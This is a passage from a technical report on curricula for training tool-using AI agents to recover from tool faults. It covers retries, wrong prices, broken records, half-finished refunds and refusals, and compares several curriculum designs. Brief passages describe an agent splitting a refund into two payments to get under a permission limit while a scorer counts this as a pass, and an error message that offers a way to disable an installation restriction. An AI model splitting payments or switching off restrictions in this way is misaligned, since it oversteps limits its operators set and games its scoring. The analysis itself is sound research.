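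*Bench2Robust* penalizes extra steps instead. During training, each step after the twelfth reduces the reward for a completed task by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 30%. The agent learns to take fewer steps, but a 29-second call reduces its reward no more than a 1-second call does.

### Persistence

Let $r$ be the chance that a retry fails again after a fault. If the retries are independent and the agent makes up to $R$ of them, it recovers with probability

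$$P(\text{recovery}) = 1 - r^R$$

With three retries, an agent recovers 87.5% of the time at $r = 0.5$, 27% at $r = 0.9$, and never at $r = 1$. The curve is smooth but gets steeper as $r$ approaches 1. Raising $r$ from 0.50 to 0.52 lowers recovery by 1.6 points, while raising it from 0.98 to 1 lowers recovery by 5.9 points. More retries make the end of the curve steeper. With 20 retries, an agent recovers 88% of the time at $r = 0.9$ and 33% at $r = 0.98$, so the step from 0.98 to 1 lowers recovery by 33 points.

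Many injectors have no separate setting for persistence. When the injector draws afresh on every call, a retry fails with the same probability as any other call, so $r$ equals $p$. To separate the two, the injector only needs to store whether each tool's last call faulted, then use $r$ for that tool's next call if it did and $p$ otherwise.

The self-healing study's results roughly fit the formula. With 1, 2, 3 and 5 recovery attempts, the retry-only method failed 14.7%, 6.2%, 3.3% and 0.8% of tasks, respectively. Each extra attempt roughly halved the failures, which corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.48. These figures are averages over two fault rates and come from simulated agents, so the fit is weak evidence of how language models behave.

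Chen and colleagues tested something close to persistence with real models. They changed two limits together, the maximum number of faults per episode and the maximum number in a row on the same tool, and kept the fault rate at 40%.

| Faults allowed per episode | Faults allowed in a row on one tool | Base model | Trained, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 23.9% | 52.2% |
| 5 | 2 | 21.6% | 43.8% |
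| 7 | 3 | 21.9% | 41.8% |

The base model's results are flat to within sampling error. The trained model lost 8.4 points when the limits rose from the first row to the second, and 2.0 more from the second to the third. A likely explanation is that a single retry always works in the first row but fails 40% of the time in the second. Persistence makes no difference to an agent that gives up at the first error, as the base model often did. For such an agent, a curriculum that widened persistence would either widen all the way without stopping or never widen at all, depending on whether the agent's initial pass rate was above the threshold.

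Retries may also fail together, which the formula doesn't account for. If the refund tool is down for a minute, ten retries in ten seconds all fail, but one retry after a minute works. The same average fault rate can therefore describe very different conditions. In a 20-call task with a 5% fault rate, independent faults affect 64% of episodes, usually once or twice each. If the faults come as outages that last the whole episode, every call fails in 5% of episodes and no calls fail in the rest.

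The more serious problem is that the right response changes partway along the scale. An agent that keeps retrying a tool with failure rate $r$ needs $1/(1-r)$ calls on average to succeed, which is 2 calls at $r = 0.5$ and 10 at $r = 0.9$. Suppose the look-up tool is failing and the refund agent could get the same information in three steps by asking the customer for her receipt. Retrying takes fewer steps on average as long as $r$ is below two thirds, and above that the agent should ask for the receipt.

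Pass rates may not jump there, because both strategies take the same number of calls at the crossover. The loss from keeping the old strategy grows gradually, and at $r = 0.9$ the agent makes ten calls where three would do. An agent that has practised only at low persistence has had no reason to try switching, so it may not discover the better strategy until its performance has fallen. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem with recovery in general. Their base model rarely recovered from faults by itself, which left reinforcement learning with little to reward, so they added the hints during training.

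The agent also has to infer $r$. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a study of nine fault types in a sandbox of files, databases and scripts, uses two values. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases clear on half of all retries, and the other six types never clear. An agent that couldn't tell which kind it had met, and thought both equally likely, should put the chance of a lasting fault at 67% after one failed retry, 80% after two and 89% after three. In this sandbox the agent can tell them apart by the error message, but what it learns from the message holds only there. Malformed output never clears in this sandbox but usually clears on the next call in *Bench2Robust*, so an agent trained in one would learn the wrong habit for the other.

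The reward can also move the crossover. *Bench2Robust* halves the training reward if the agent makes the same call three times and removes it after four, which in practice allows two retries. With $R = 2$, recovery is 75% at $r = 0.5$ and 19% at $r = 0.9$, so an agent trained this way should switch tools earlier than one penalized only for the time it takes.

At $r = 1$, an agent with no other route can only stop and tell the customer. Chen and colleagues include such episodes in training but leave them out of their test results, because the scoring gives no credit for stopping. ADR would never reach $r = 1$. Suppose the refund agent passes 90% of episodes without faults, every practice episode contains one fault that only retries can fix, and the agent retries up to three times. Its pass rate at the edge of the range is then $0.9\,(1-r^3)$. If the range widens only while the agent passes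 at least 60% of the edge episodes, widening stops at about $r = 0.69$. The agent would practise on faults that clear after a few tries but never on a tool that stays broken, which is where it most needs to learn to stop.

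## Which faults resist a single severity dial?

Fault rate, delay and persistence control how often a tool fails and for how long, but not what goes wrong when it does. A curriculum could also try to grade the failure itself, usually by raising an obvious number, but this does not make the agent's task steadily harder. Such numbers include how far off a wrong price is, how much text a broken record loses, how many steps of a refund are completed before it stops, and how many requests a tool refuses.

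### A wrong price can be too small to matter or too large to believe

Suppose the look-up tool overstates the price of the $60 kettle. The refund agent pays whatever price it reads unless it suspects a mistake. If it does, it asks the customer for her receipt and refunds the right amount. The shop accepts any refund within $2 of the true price. The chances of paying in this table are made up, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

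| Price returned | Chance the agent pays it | Pass rate | Average loss to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| $61 | 99% | 100% | $0.99 |
| $65 | 95% | 5% | $4.75 |
| $80 | 80% | 20% | $16.00 |
| $120 | 45% | 55% | $27.00 |
| $300 | 10% | 90% | $24.00 |
| $1,000 | 1% | 99% | $9.40 |

A tiny error is hard to notice but does little harm, and a large one is easy to notice, so difficulty peaks somewhere in between. Where it peaks depends on the scoring. If an episode either passes or fails, the hardest price is $65, the smallest error in the table that counts. If the score is the money lost, the hardest price is $120.

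The hump can keep ADR from reaching higher prices where the agent would do well. Suppose ADR raises the top of the price range by one row when the agent passes at least 60% of episodes there, and lowers it by one row when the agent passes 40% or less. The agent meets the 60% threshold at $61, so the top moves to $65. There the agent passes 5% of episodes, so the top moves back to $61, and the cycle repeats. The agent would pass 90% of episodes at $300 and 99% at $1,000, but boundary sampling tests only the edge of the range, which can't reach those prices until the agent passes at $65, $80 and $120.

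The agent practises at $65, so it might improve enough there for the range to widen, but with a 5% pass rate, progress would probably be slow. If the agent tries each task eight times, all eight attempts fail about two thirds of the time, and training that compares attempts learns nothing when that happens. At $120 the agent would succeed about half the time, which would give training much more to compare. A curriculum that began at $1,000 and worked down would therefore give the agent easier tasks first, but it would no longer start from a working tool. Larger steps wouldn't help either, because the agent could pass at $300 and the curriculum would miss its failures at lower prices.

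### Evidence for the two sides of the hump

No study seems to have measured the whole curve for one kind of error, but several cover parts of it. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, describe the easy side, where errors are too small to matter. They set a threshold $\epsilon$ and treat a wrong output as critical only beyond it:

$$d(o, o^*) > \epsilon \implies s(\hat{y}\mid o) < s(\hat{y}\mid o^*)$$

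Here $o$ is the tool's output, $o^*$ is the correct output, $d$ is the distance between them, and $s$ is the score of the agent's final answer $\hat{y}$. In the refund example, $\epsilon$ is $2. This is a definition, not a measurement, and the threshold depends on the task. If a robot has to fetch a tomato, labeling the tomato an apple matters, but mislabeling the bread probably doesn't.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the other side of the hump, where errors become too large to believe. They gave 14 models arithmetic problems and a program that ran their code, then altered the numbers the program printed. When the error was between 1% and 100%, the models used the wrong number in their final answer 35.5% of the time. When it was between 101% and 10,000%, they did so 24.5% of the time. The models differed a great deal. Gemini 3.7 Flash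 went from 8.3% to 0.7%, while GPT-5.4-nano went only from 60.4% to 54.7%, although it solved 93.6% of the problems without the tool.

*ClashEval* (2024) found the same trend with altered facts in documents. The further the altered value was from a model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it. But the analysis fitted a straight line and measured how often models adopted an error, not how much harm the error did, so it could not have shown a hump.

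The size of an error in dollars may also be the wrong thing to measure. Sun and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, to accept or reject results from a faulty calculator. The models' rejection rate depended more on how many characters had changed than on the numerical gap. A price of $59.99 is a cent away from $60.00 but differs from it by four characters, while $80.00 and $600.00 are much further away and differ by only one character each. The easiest error to spot was a reversed sign for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, but a wrong order of magnitude for GPT-3.5 and Command-R.

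Errors in words have no obvious size. Yang and colleagues altered web search results for 418 factual questions in three ways. Models adopted a real but outdated or easily confused answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, in 68.0% of cases. They adopted an invented name or implausible number in 36.9% of cases, and a real answer to some other question, such as "11" for the chancellor, in 12.6%. It would be hard to predict from each error's distance from the truth that models adopt invented answers about three times as often as answers of the wrong kind.

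The made-up table assumes that an agent acts on the errors it suspects, which isn't always true. When two Qwen reasoning models passed along a wrong arithmetic result, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of those runs. Across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that used altered content included a warning to the user.

Agents also often fail to notice silent errors. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected single faults into multi-step tasks for six models. Agents treated the reply as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the fault was an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it was a silent one, mostly a number moved by 20% to 60%, a dropped list item or a replaced field. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials when the tool had worked correctly. Yet after silent errors, agents reached the same final state as in a fault-free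 run about as often as two fault-free runs matched each other (60.4% against 63.3%). Kraishan's explanation is that a wrong value that an agent only reads changes what it tells the user, not what it does. The same error would do more damage with a refund agent, which copies the price into a payment.

A habit of checking can flatten the hump. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) tested two models on 31 mathematics problems and replaced one tool result with a plausible wrong one. Accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and to 81.5% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the agents had to reconsider their work before submitting, both models returned to 100%. When consulting an independent reviewer was optional, the agents did so in only 7 of 54 trials, and accuracy stayed near 80%. The problems were easy enough to solve without tools, and a repeated call returned the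 right value, so checking would probably help less on harder tasks.

### How often a wrong value reaches the answer

AgentProp-Bench measures how far an error spreads when it enters at the start of a task. Most of its 2,000 main tasks involve simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. In the current version of *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) changes one argument of the agent's first call after the agent has written it, for example from London to Manchester. The tool then correctly answers the wrong question, which for the agent is a silent wrong result. The same model also attempts each task without the change.

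Over 1,085 such pairs from seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The starting rate was high partly because the instructions did not list the tools' parameters, which led to many invalid calls. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and no invalid ones, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. With the change, the agents failed 67.1% of the tasks they had solved without it. Gurram selected this subset by what happened after the injection, so the larger effect is descriptive, not a clean causal estimate.

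When the altered call ran without error, the injected value itself appeared in 22.1% of final answers. The fault affected more answers than that, because an answer can give Manchester's temperature without mentioning Manchester. It was rare for agents to notice the problem and repeat the call with the right argument.

An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents* (2026), estimated the chance that an injected error leads to a wrong answer at about 0.62. Gurram has withdrawn that figure. The calculation partly used the wrong answer as evidence that the error had spread, and it selected many runs in which the altered call never took effect. The result also depends on the scorer. Three language models judging the same 1,085 pairs against short task descriptions found a rise of only 2.5 points.

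Tool errors can spread to the final answer even more often in specialised work. *RSure-Agent* (2026) tested a GPT-5 agent that analyses satellite images on three benchmarks. In 93–97% of the tasks where a tool returned something wrong, the agent adopted a wrong observation and gave a wrong answer consistent with it. Adding a step that verifies each observation lowered this to 70–76%.

None of this provides a severity dial. For someone asking about London, substituting Manchester is not a larger error than substituting Leeds. Gurram also shifted dates, which can be done by larger or smaller amounts, but every shift was 180 days.

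### One missing bracket

For malformed output, the natural dial is the share of the reply that is damaged. Suppose the look-up tool sends this record, which is 72 characters long:

`{"order": 1182, "item": "kettle", "status": "delivered", "price": 60.00}`

If a connection drops the closing bracket of a record, a strict parser rejects the whole record, just as it would if half the text were missing. Many systems parse a reply before the agent sees it and pass on only an error message when parsing fails. In these systems, the agent receives the same message whether 1% or 50% of the text is missing, so a severity dial for truncation has only two positions, intact and broken.

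An agent that reads the raw text can cope with losing the closing bracket and the three characters before it, because what remains still ends in "60". Losing a fifth character changes the price to 6, and losing a sixth removes it. The record therefore goes from usable to useless as the loss grows from 6% to 8%. If the tool had put the price straight after the order number, the connection could have dropped the last 42 characters, or 58% of the record, without affecting the price. The point where the record becomes useless depends on its layout and on which information the task needs.

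The fifth character may be the worst one to lose. Some programs repair broken records by closing any open brackets, which would turn this one into a valid record with a price of $6. The agent would then underpay the customer by $54 and see no error message. The fault would be a silent wrong result, and losing more text would make it explicit again. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that agents given persistently misleading replies could do worse than the same agents given no task evidence. So a slightly damaged record could be harder for an agent than one that is mostly missing, which would be another hump in difficulty.

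Damaging fields at random smooths the jump for an agent that reads raw text. Suppose a record has ten fields and the refund needs two of them. Deleting one field at random removes something the agent needs 20% of the time, deleting three does so 53% of the time, and deleting five 78%. This scale is usable, but it measures the chance of losing needed information, which the designer can calculate only by knowing what each task needs. Random damage also doesn't smooth the jump for a system with a strict parser, unless the injector keeps the brackets and commas in place. In that case the fault becomes partial data, which the benchmarks treat as a separate type.

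No study seems to have varied how much of a reply is damaged and measured the effect. *Bench2Robust* and AgentRobustBench both inject unparseable replies but do not grade them. The closest evidence comes from other formatting errors. Kraishan included a fault that rejected a call as if one parameter had been renamed. Agents noticed it in 91.2% of trials, about as often as a timeout (91.6%), but it added 1.85 steps on average, compared with 0.53 for a timeout.

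An agent's own small formatting errors can also cancel an entire call. In AgentProp-Bench, if a message contains both a tool call and a final answer, the program that reads it accepts the answer and drops the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs where a commercial model was tested with an altered argument and no tool ran. Agents also wrote "duration" where the calendar tool expected "duration_minutes", and the tool rejected the whole request. When Gurram listed the parameters in the instructions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on working tools rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

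### A refund that stops halfway

The natural dial for a partial write is the number of steps out of $n$ that took effect (were committed). Suppose the refund tool marks the order as refunded, instructs the bank to pay, and then enters the payment in the shop's accounts. In every case below, the agent receives the same vague error message. The last two columns show what happens if it calls the tool again. An unguarded tool runs all three steps, while a guarded tool refuses any order already marked as refunded.

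| Steps committed | State after the failure | Second call, unguarded tool | Second call, guarded tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | Nothing has changed | Customer gets $60 | Customer gets $60 |
| 1 of 3 | Marked as refunded, no money sent | Customer gets $60 | Refused, customer gets nothing |
| 2 of 3 | Money sent, accounts incomplete | Customer gets $120 | Refused, customer has $60, accounts still wrong |
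| 3 of 3 | Everything done, confirmation lost | Customer gets $120 | Refused, customer has $60 |

If a tool call returns an error before any of its three steps commits, the agent should retry it, but if all three have committed, the call succeeded despite the error and the agent should leave it alone. These two cases require opposite responses, and the agent can't tell them apart from the error message. If only one or two steps have committed, the shop's records are inconsistent.

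Difficulty doesn't follow the number of committed steps, because the harm also depends on which steps they were and how the tool treats repeated calls. With the unguarded tool, an agent that always calls again does well after zero or one committed steps but pays the customer twice after two or three. With the guarded tool, the customer gets the right amount unless exactly one step was committed. If the tool paid the bank first and marked the order afterwards, a failure after one step would leave the customer paid and the order open, and a second call would pay her twice even with the guard.

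Engineers usually deal with repeated calls by making them idempotent, which means that repeating a call has no further effect. Setting a price to $60 is idempotent, because doing it twice leaves the price at $60. Sending $60 is not, but a payment tool can make it so by requiring a unique key with each request. If the agent repeats a request with the same key, the tool does not send the money again.

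Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested how much this solves. The study is a preprint about the runtime, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls, and it uses a simulated system that stores alerts, tickets and cases. The full version of the runtime has four parts that matter here:

- It checks that the agent is authorised before acting.
- It keeps a ledger, where it records each action before starting it and again when it finishes.
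- It attaches a key to each action so that the target system can ignore repeats.
- After a crash, it asks the target system what actually happened, which is called reconciliation.

Xu injected ten classes of fault, such as crashes and lost replies, and compared the full runtime with three simpler ones and with versions missing some of its parts. A separate record of changes to the target system showed the true outcome. Xu ran 7,513 trials on each of Windows and Linux, and the main comparisons came out the same on both.

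| Test | Full runtime | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Action carried out more than once after a crash or a duplicate request | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 for each simpler runtime |
| Action carried out but never recorded as finished | 0 of 170 | 170 of 170 without the ledger |
| Successful recovery after a restart | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 without the ledger |
| Outcome still unknown after a crash that followed the action | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 without reconciliation |

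The title refers to the result in the last row. The version without reconciliation never carried out an action twice, because the target system still ignored repeats, but it could not determine whether an interrupted action had happened. A refund agent without reconciliation would not pay the customer twice, but it couldn't honestly email her that the money was on its way.

A further test, in which replies were lost or delayed, gave a result similar to that of the guarded refund tool. In each half of this test, the simpler runtimes duplicated all 16 alerts and all 17 ticket updates but none of the 17 changes of case status. A status change required the case to be in a particular earlier state, so the second request failed once the first had succeeded.

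The safeguards reduced throughput: the full runtime handled about one seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. It also recorded an action as finished only when evidence had been stored, so when Xu made the evidence writes fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

These numbers describe the behavior of software, not agents, because Xu replayed 96 prerecorded model responses and no model ever reacted to a fault. The trials also reuse only 24 cases. Each action made a single change in the target system, so faults could fall only before or after that change, which covers the two ends of the severity dial but not the middle. The closest case to a half-finished refund is an action that the target system carried out but the runtime never recorded as finished.

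In a curriculum, the number of committed steps doesn't set a difficulty until the designer has also decided what a repeated call does. If every step of the refund tool were idempotent and a second call completed whatever was missing, an agent that always called again would succeed whether 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps had committed. Without that guarantee, the same agent might pay the refund twice.

### There is no half refusal

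A single permission error has no degrees of severity, because a tool either issues the refund or returns a 403. The designer can instead vary the share of calls that the tool refuses, or the scope of what it refuses. For example, a shop could lower its agent's refund limit from $500 to $200, $100 and then $50. Across many orders with different prices, the share of refunds above the limit rises gradually. But for a customer returning a $60 kettle, nothing changes until the limit drops below $60, and then the tool refuses the whole refund.

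The larger problem is that a final refusal changes the goal. The agent then succeeds by stopping and passing the request on instead of getting the customer her $60. An agent that kept to the old goal could evade the $50 limit by sending two $30 refunds, and a scorer that checked only the customer's balance would count this as a pass.

Made-up pass rates illustrate the effect on ADR. Suppose the agent passes 90% of episodes when the tool works, but the tool permanently refuses a share $f$ of refunds. If only paying the customer counts as success, the agent can't pass a refused episode within the rules, so its best possible pass rate is $0.9\,(1-f)$. With a threshold of 60%, the range stops widening at $f = 1/3$ however well the agent handles refusals. If the scorer also gives credit for stopping properly, an agent that has learned to do this might pass 90% at every value of $f$, so the range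 widens all the way without the episodes getting harder for it. An agent that keeps trying still passes less often as $f$ rises, but $f$ then measures how often continuing to try is wrong.

Existing tests mostly score an agent's response to a refusal by whether it reaches the original goal. In Kraishan's study, the fault closest to a final refusal was a message that a tool was no longer available. Agents noticed the message in 91.2% of trials but reached the final state of a fault-free run in only 39.9%. Of the four faults, only this one clearly lowered that rate. Some of the agents that didn't reach that state may have failed to find another way to finish the task. But an agent that believed the message, stopped and told the user would usually count as a failure too, because it would leave a different final state from a completed task.

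Refusal messages can also be ambiguous. *TraceDance* (2026) builds tests from recorded agent sessions, including one on how an agent responds to an error message containing a correction to the call or an instruction not to retry. In the example, a scheduled job checks the prices of three stocks, and a tool returns an error because changes to the computer's Python installation are not allowed. The message also includes a way to disable the error. Using it would complete the job, but whether that counts as recovery or overstepping depends on what the computer's owner permits.

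Human scorers can make the same mistake as automatic ones. AgentProp-Bench includes 100 runs that three people marked as correct or incorrect by comparing the agent's answer with a short description such as "Event deleted". Gurram's automatic check of the calls and the data they returned gave a different result from the majority in 18 runs. In four of them, the agent had correctly declined to book an occupied slot or to cancel an event that did not exist. The annotators marked these runs as wrong because the description was of a completed action. A refund agent trained on such scores would lose reward whenever it correctly accepted a refusal.

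## How can fault types without an order enter a widening curriculum?

Unlike friction, a timeout, a broken record and a refusal can't be ordered from less to more. Training the robot hand raised a milder version of this problem, because some of the things its designers wanted to vary were whole numbers, and others were disturbances they couldn't describe in advance.

### Counts and random interference

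Akkaya and colleagues made the simulated hand respond to commands a whole number of time steps late. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how many different delays are possible, and the simulator picks one of them with equal probability:

$$l \sim C[\lambda]$$

Here $l$ is the delay, and $C[n]$ picks one of $n$ values with equal probability. Going from two values to three adds one longer delay and keeps the shorter ones. Their parameters for training the vision system include another whole number, the number of lights in the scene, but they give no formula for it.

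The same method works for tool faults that can be counted, such as the number of faults in an episode or the number of retries that fail before a tool recovers. But the average score at the edge of the range can hide failure on the longest delay. With three possible delays, only a third of the edge episodes contain the longest one, so a controller that passed 90% of episodes with the two shorter delays and none with the longest would still average 60%. The method also can't handle fault types, since "the first three types" is undefined until someone puts the types in order.

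For disturbances that nobody had thought to simulate, the team used a second controller, a neural network with random weights that changed every episode. They blended its commands into those of the trained controller:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{robot}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{adv}}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ sets how much control a random network takes from the trained controller, from none at $\alpha = 0$ to all at $\alpha = 1$. Arbitrary interference has no natural scale, but $\alpha$ gives it one that starts at no fault, and automatic domain randomization (ADR) can widen the range of $\alpha$. Random networks worked better than adversaries trained to make the hand fail. Akkaya and colleagues think this is because random networks are more varied, though trained adversaries are stronger.

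The blend works because the average of two joint movements is also a joint movement, but tool replies can't be usefully averaged. The average of a $60 price and an $80 price is $70, which is just another wrong price, and an order record and a 403 error have no average.

An injector can still use the weight as a probability, by replacing the whole reply some of the time. The injectors built by Chen and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues already return either the real reply or a faulty one, never a blend. If the injector decides once per episode whether the fault occurs, with probability $q$, the pass rate of a given agent is

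$$P(q) = (1-q)\,P_{\text{clean}} + q\,P_{\text{fault}}$$

This is a straight line, so if the fault makes the task harder, $q$ meets all four of ADR's requirements for a parameter, even when the fault itself is abrupt.

The weakness is that success on clean episodes can hide failure on faulty ones. An agent that passes 90% of clean episodes and 10% of faulty ones still passes 60% overall at $q = 0.375$. With a threshold of 60%, its range would widen that far before it had learned to handle the fault.

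### One rate for each fault type

The simplest design gives each fault type its own range of rates, which starts at zero and widens separately from the others. This needs no ranking of the types, but it assumes that more of any one fault never makes the task easier and that the agent can learn to handle several types at once.

ADR needs few changes for this. Only one end of each range moves, the cap is 1, and the thresholds are pass rates instead of counts of successes. Akkaya and colleagues did something similar for their vision system, widening a range if at least 70% of test images met every accuracy target and narrowing it if 30% or fewer did.

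```
for each fault type i:
    top[i] = 0
    results[i] = empty

repeat until training ends:
    for each fault type j:
        rate[j] = random number between 0 and top[j]

    testing = coin toss
    if testing:
        i = random fault type
        rate[i] = top[i]

    for each fault type j:
        inject j in this episode with probability rate[j]
    run the episode, record pass or fail, train on it

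    if testing:
        add the pass or fail to results[i]
        if results[i] holds m episodes:
            average = share of passes in results[i]
            empty results[i]
            if average >= upper threshold:
                top[i] = min(1, top[i] + step)
            else if average <= lower threshold:
                top[i] = max(0, top[i] - step)
```

The following trace uses made-up numbers for the refund agent and three fault types. The agent passes 90% of fault-free episodes. In round 2 it recovers from 50% of timeouts, 60% of malformed records and 10% of wrong prices, and from round 3 onwards it recovers from 80%, 90% and 20% respectively. It fails any episode in which it doesn't recover from a fault. The step is 0.2, which is much larger than a real run would use. A range widens at a pass rate of 70% or more and narrows at 60% or less. Each cell gives the top of the range,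 the pass rate in tests there, and what the algorithm does next.

| Round | Timeout | Malformed record | Silent wrong price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0: 90%, widen | 0: 90%, widen | 0: 90%, widen |
| 2 | 0.2: 71%, widen | 0.2: 72%, widen | 0.2: 67%, hold |
| 3 | 0.4: 75%, widen | 0.4: 76%, widen | 0.2: 71%, widen |
| 4 | 0.6: 65%, hold | 0.6: 67%, hold | 0.4: 56%, narrow |
| 5 | 0.6: 71%, widen | 0.6: 73%, widen | 0.2: 69%, hold |

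In round 4, for example, the test puts a wrong price in 40% of episodes, and the agent fails to recover in 80% of those, which leaves 68% of all episodes intact. Timeouts and malformed records each occur in 30% of episodes on average, because their rates are drawn evenly between 0 and 0.6. Timeouts leave 94% of episodes intact, and malformed records leave 97%. The pass rate is therefore $0.9 \times 0.68 \times 0.94 \times 0.97$, or 56%.

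In round 3, the range for wrong prices widens although the agent recovers from only one wrong price in five, because it had improved on the other two faults, which raised the average in every test. In round 4, the agent recovers from 90% of malformed records, but their range stops widening because wrong prices ruin so many test episodes. The ranges for timeouts and malformed records widen again only after the range for wrong prices has narrowed.

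One remedy is to judge each fault type only on episodes in which that fault occurred. The test then measures recovery from the fault directly, though other faults in the same episode still lower the score a little. The test episodes have to inject the fault every time, because at a rate of zero it would otherwise never occur. Those episodes also give the agent its first practice with the fault. The drawback is that the top of the rate range no longer affects the test much, so the range mostly sets how much practice the agent gets. As a result, a type's range tends to stay near zero until the agent copes with the fault, then widen all the way.

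Each additional type also needs its own tests. With nine types, 240 test episodes per move and a step of 0.02, widening every rate to 0.4 takes at least 43,200 test episodes and about as many ordinary ones. Together they fill roughly 42 batches of 2,048 episodes, the batch size in the noise-training study described earlier. By then, about 87% of ordinary episodes would contain at least one fault, so the designer would probably also want to cap the number of faults per episode.

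### Why one entropy figure can't describe mixed ranges

Akkaya and colleagues use a single entropy, the average logarithm of the ranges' widths, to summarise how far training has widened the ranges. This measure has three problems for a mixture of tool-fault parameters.

The first problem is that the average log width depends on the units. Suppose one range is a fault rate from 0 to 0.2 and another is an average delay from 0 to 13 seconds. The logarithms of the widths are −1.61 and 2.56, which average 0.48. If the delay is in milliseconds, its width is 13,000 and the average becomes 3.93, although the environment is the same. Doubling both ranges would add only 0.69.

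Akkaya and colleagues divide the entropy by the number of parameters to compare different sets of parameters. That corrects for their number but not for their units, and the robot hand has the same problem in a milder form. A range of width 1 covers a 2.7-fold change in the cube's sliding friction but only a 16% change in its size, because the formulas multiply friction by $e^{\lambda}$ and size by $e^{0.15\lambda}$. The entropy is still useful for following one run with a fixed set of parameters, since changing a unit adds the same constant throughout training.

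A range of zero width causes a worse problem, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If a curriculum has widened eight fault rates to 0.4 and has not moved the ninth, its entropy is minus infinity, the same as before training began. Starting each range at a small positive width avoids this, but raising a rate from 0.001 to 0.002 then adds as much to the entropy as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8.

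The third problem is that the entropy of a list is a different quantity. For categories with probabilities $p_i$, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy of a distribution over fault types is zero for a single type and 1.61 for five equally likely ones. Unlike the entropy of a range, it can't be negative and has no units, but it depends on how finely the designer divides the list. Splitting permission errors evenly into 401 and 403 codes would raise it from 1.61 to 1.75, even if the agent's task stayed the same. Adding it to the logarithm of a delay range would produce a number with no clear meaning.

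Even if every parameter is a rate, the average doesn't show which fault is lagging. After round 5 of the trace, the ranges reach 0.8 for timeouts, 0.8 for malformed records and 0.2 for wrong prices. An agent whose ranges reached 0.2 for timeouts and 0.8 for the other two would have the same entropy but different weaknesses.

The remedy is to report each dimension separately, in its own units, with the pass rate at its edge. This can also be done for agents that were not trained with ADR. Akkaya and colleagues froze the controller trained on hand-set ranges and ran ADR until the ranges stopped changing, which gave them an entropy for that controller. The same procedure would show how far a frozen tool agent gets on each fault type, so two agents could be compared fault by fault.

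### A fixed list or a measured one

Another design puts the fault types in a list and moves a cut-off along it. The agent practises on every type before the cut-off, and the cut-off advances when the agent does well. This is the method for whole-number delays applied to a list of types. It assumes that the types have a single order, that this order holds throughout training, and that practice on earlier types prepares the agent for later ones. Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017) write in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* that a researcher has to supply this sort of curriculum with an order of difficulty, a threshold for mastery, and a mixture of easier tasks to stop the learner forgetting them.

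Their own experiments include a list whose order is partly arbitrary. They trained an agent to reach a target in mazes in the video game Minecraft, using five steps:

1. One room.
2. Two rooms separated by lava.
3. Two rooms separated by a wall.
4. Three rooms with both obstacles.
5. Four rooms with both obstacles.

Crossing a bridge over lava and finding a doorway in a wall are different skills, and neither is obviously harder, so steps 2 and 3 could have been swapped. Still, an agent trained on the steps in turn learned the last maze to an acceptable level, while one trained only on that maze made no progress.

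The order of the five tool faults is less constrained, because five different rankings fit all the earlier comparisons of their harm, detectability and recoverability. Chen and colleagues also train in ordered phases, but they order situations (calling again works, another tool works, nothing works) instead of fault types. A curriculum ordered by fault type stalls if the agent can't pass the next type. For example, if permission errors come third and the scorer gives no credit for stopping, the agent never reaches the later types.

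A curriculum can periodically measure how hard each fault type is for the current agent and sort the types again. This allows for the reordering seen in *Bench2Robust*, where partial data went from third easiest to hardest. It assumes that current difficulty is a good guide to what the agent should practise next, but methods differ in how they use difficulty. *PAC* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Scheduled Multi-Task Training, a 2024 method that estimates difficulty from the learner's rewards and how undecided its choices are, then gives priority to the harder tasks.

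A measured order is also noisy. With 100 episodes per type and pass rates near 40%, the difference between two types has a standard error of about 7 points, as large as the whole gap between the hardest and easiest types in *Bench2Robust* after training. The order would therefore keep changing by chance. Also, if the curriculum always favours the easiest types, the agent gets better at them, so they stay at the front and the hardest types get no practice.

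### No order at all

A curriculum doesn't need an order if it gives more practice on whatever the agent is currently learning fastest. Matiisen and colleagues fit a line to recent scores on each task and sample tasks by the absolute value of its slope, so a task also gets more practice if the learner is forgetting it. For tool faults, the score would be the pass rate on each type. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), another Minecraft study, also defines progress as the slope of the success probability. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the method as a standard baseline and starts with 16 rounds of uniform sampling. Yu and colleagues adapted the idea to language models by combining the slope of the rewards with the variation in scores across several attempts at the same prompt. On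 hard puzzles, a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 0.302 with their method, 0.267 with a method that used only the variation between attempts, and 0.255 with uniform sampling. In a separate test on mathematics, code and logic, the combined method scored 3.0% higher than the slope alone, which was unreliable on tasks that improved slowly. Yu and colleagues tested at most nine groups of tasks, as many as there are fault types in *Bench2Robust*, but none involved tools.

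### Unlocking types through a graph

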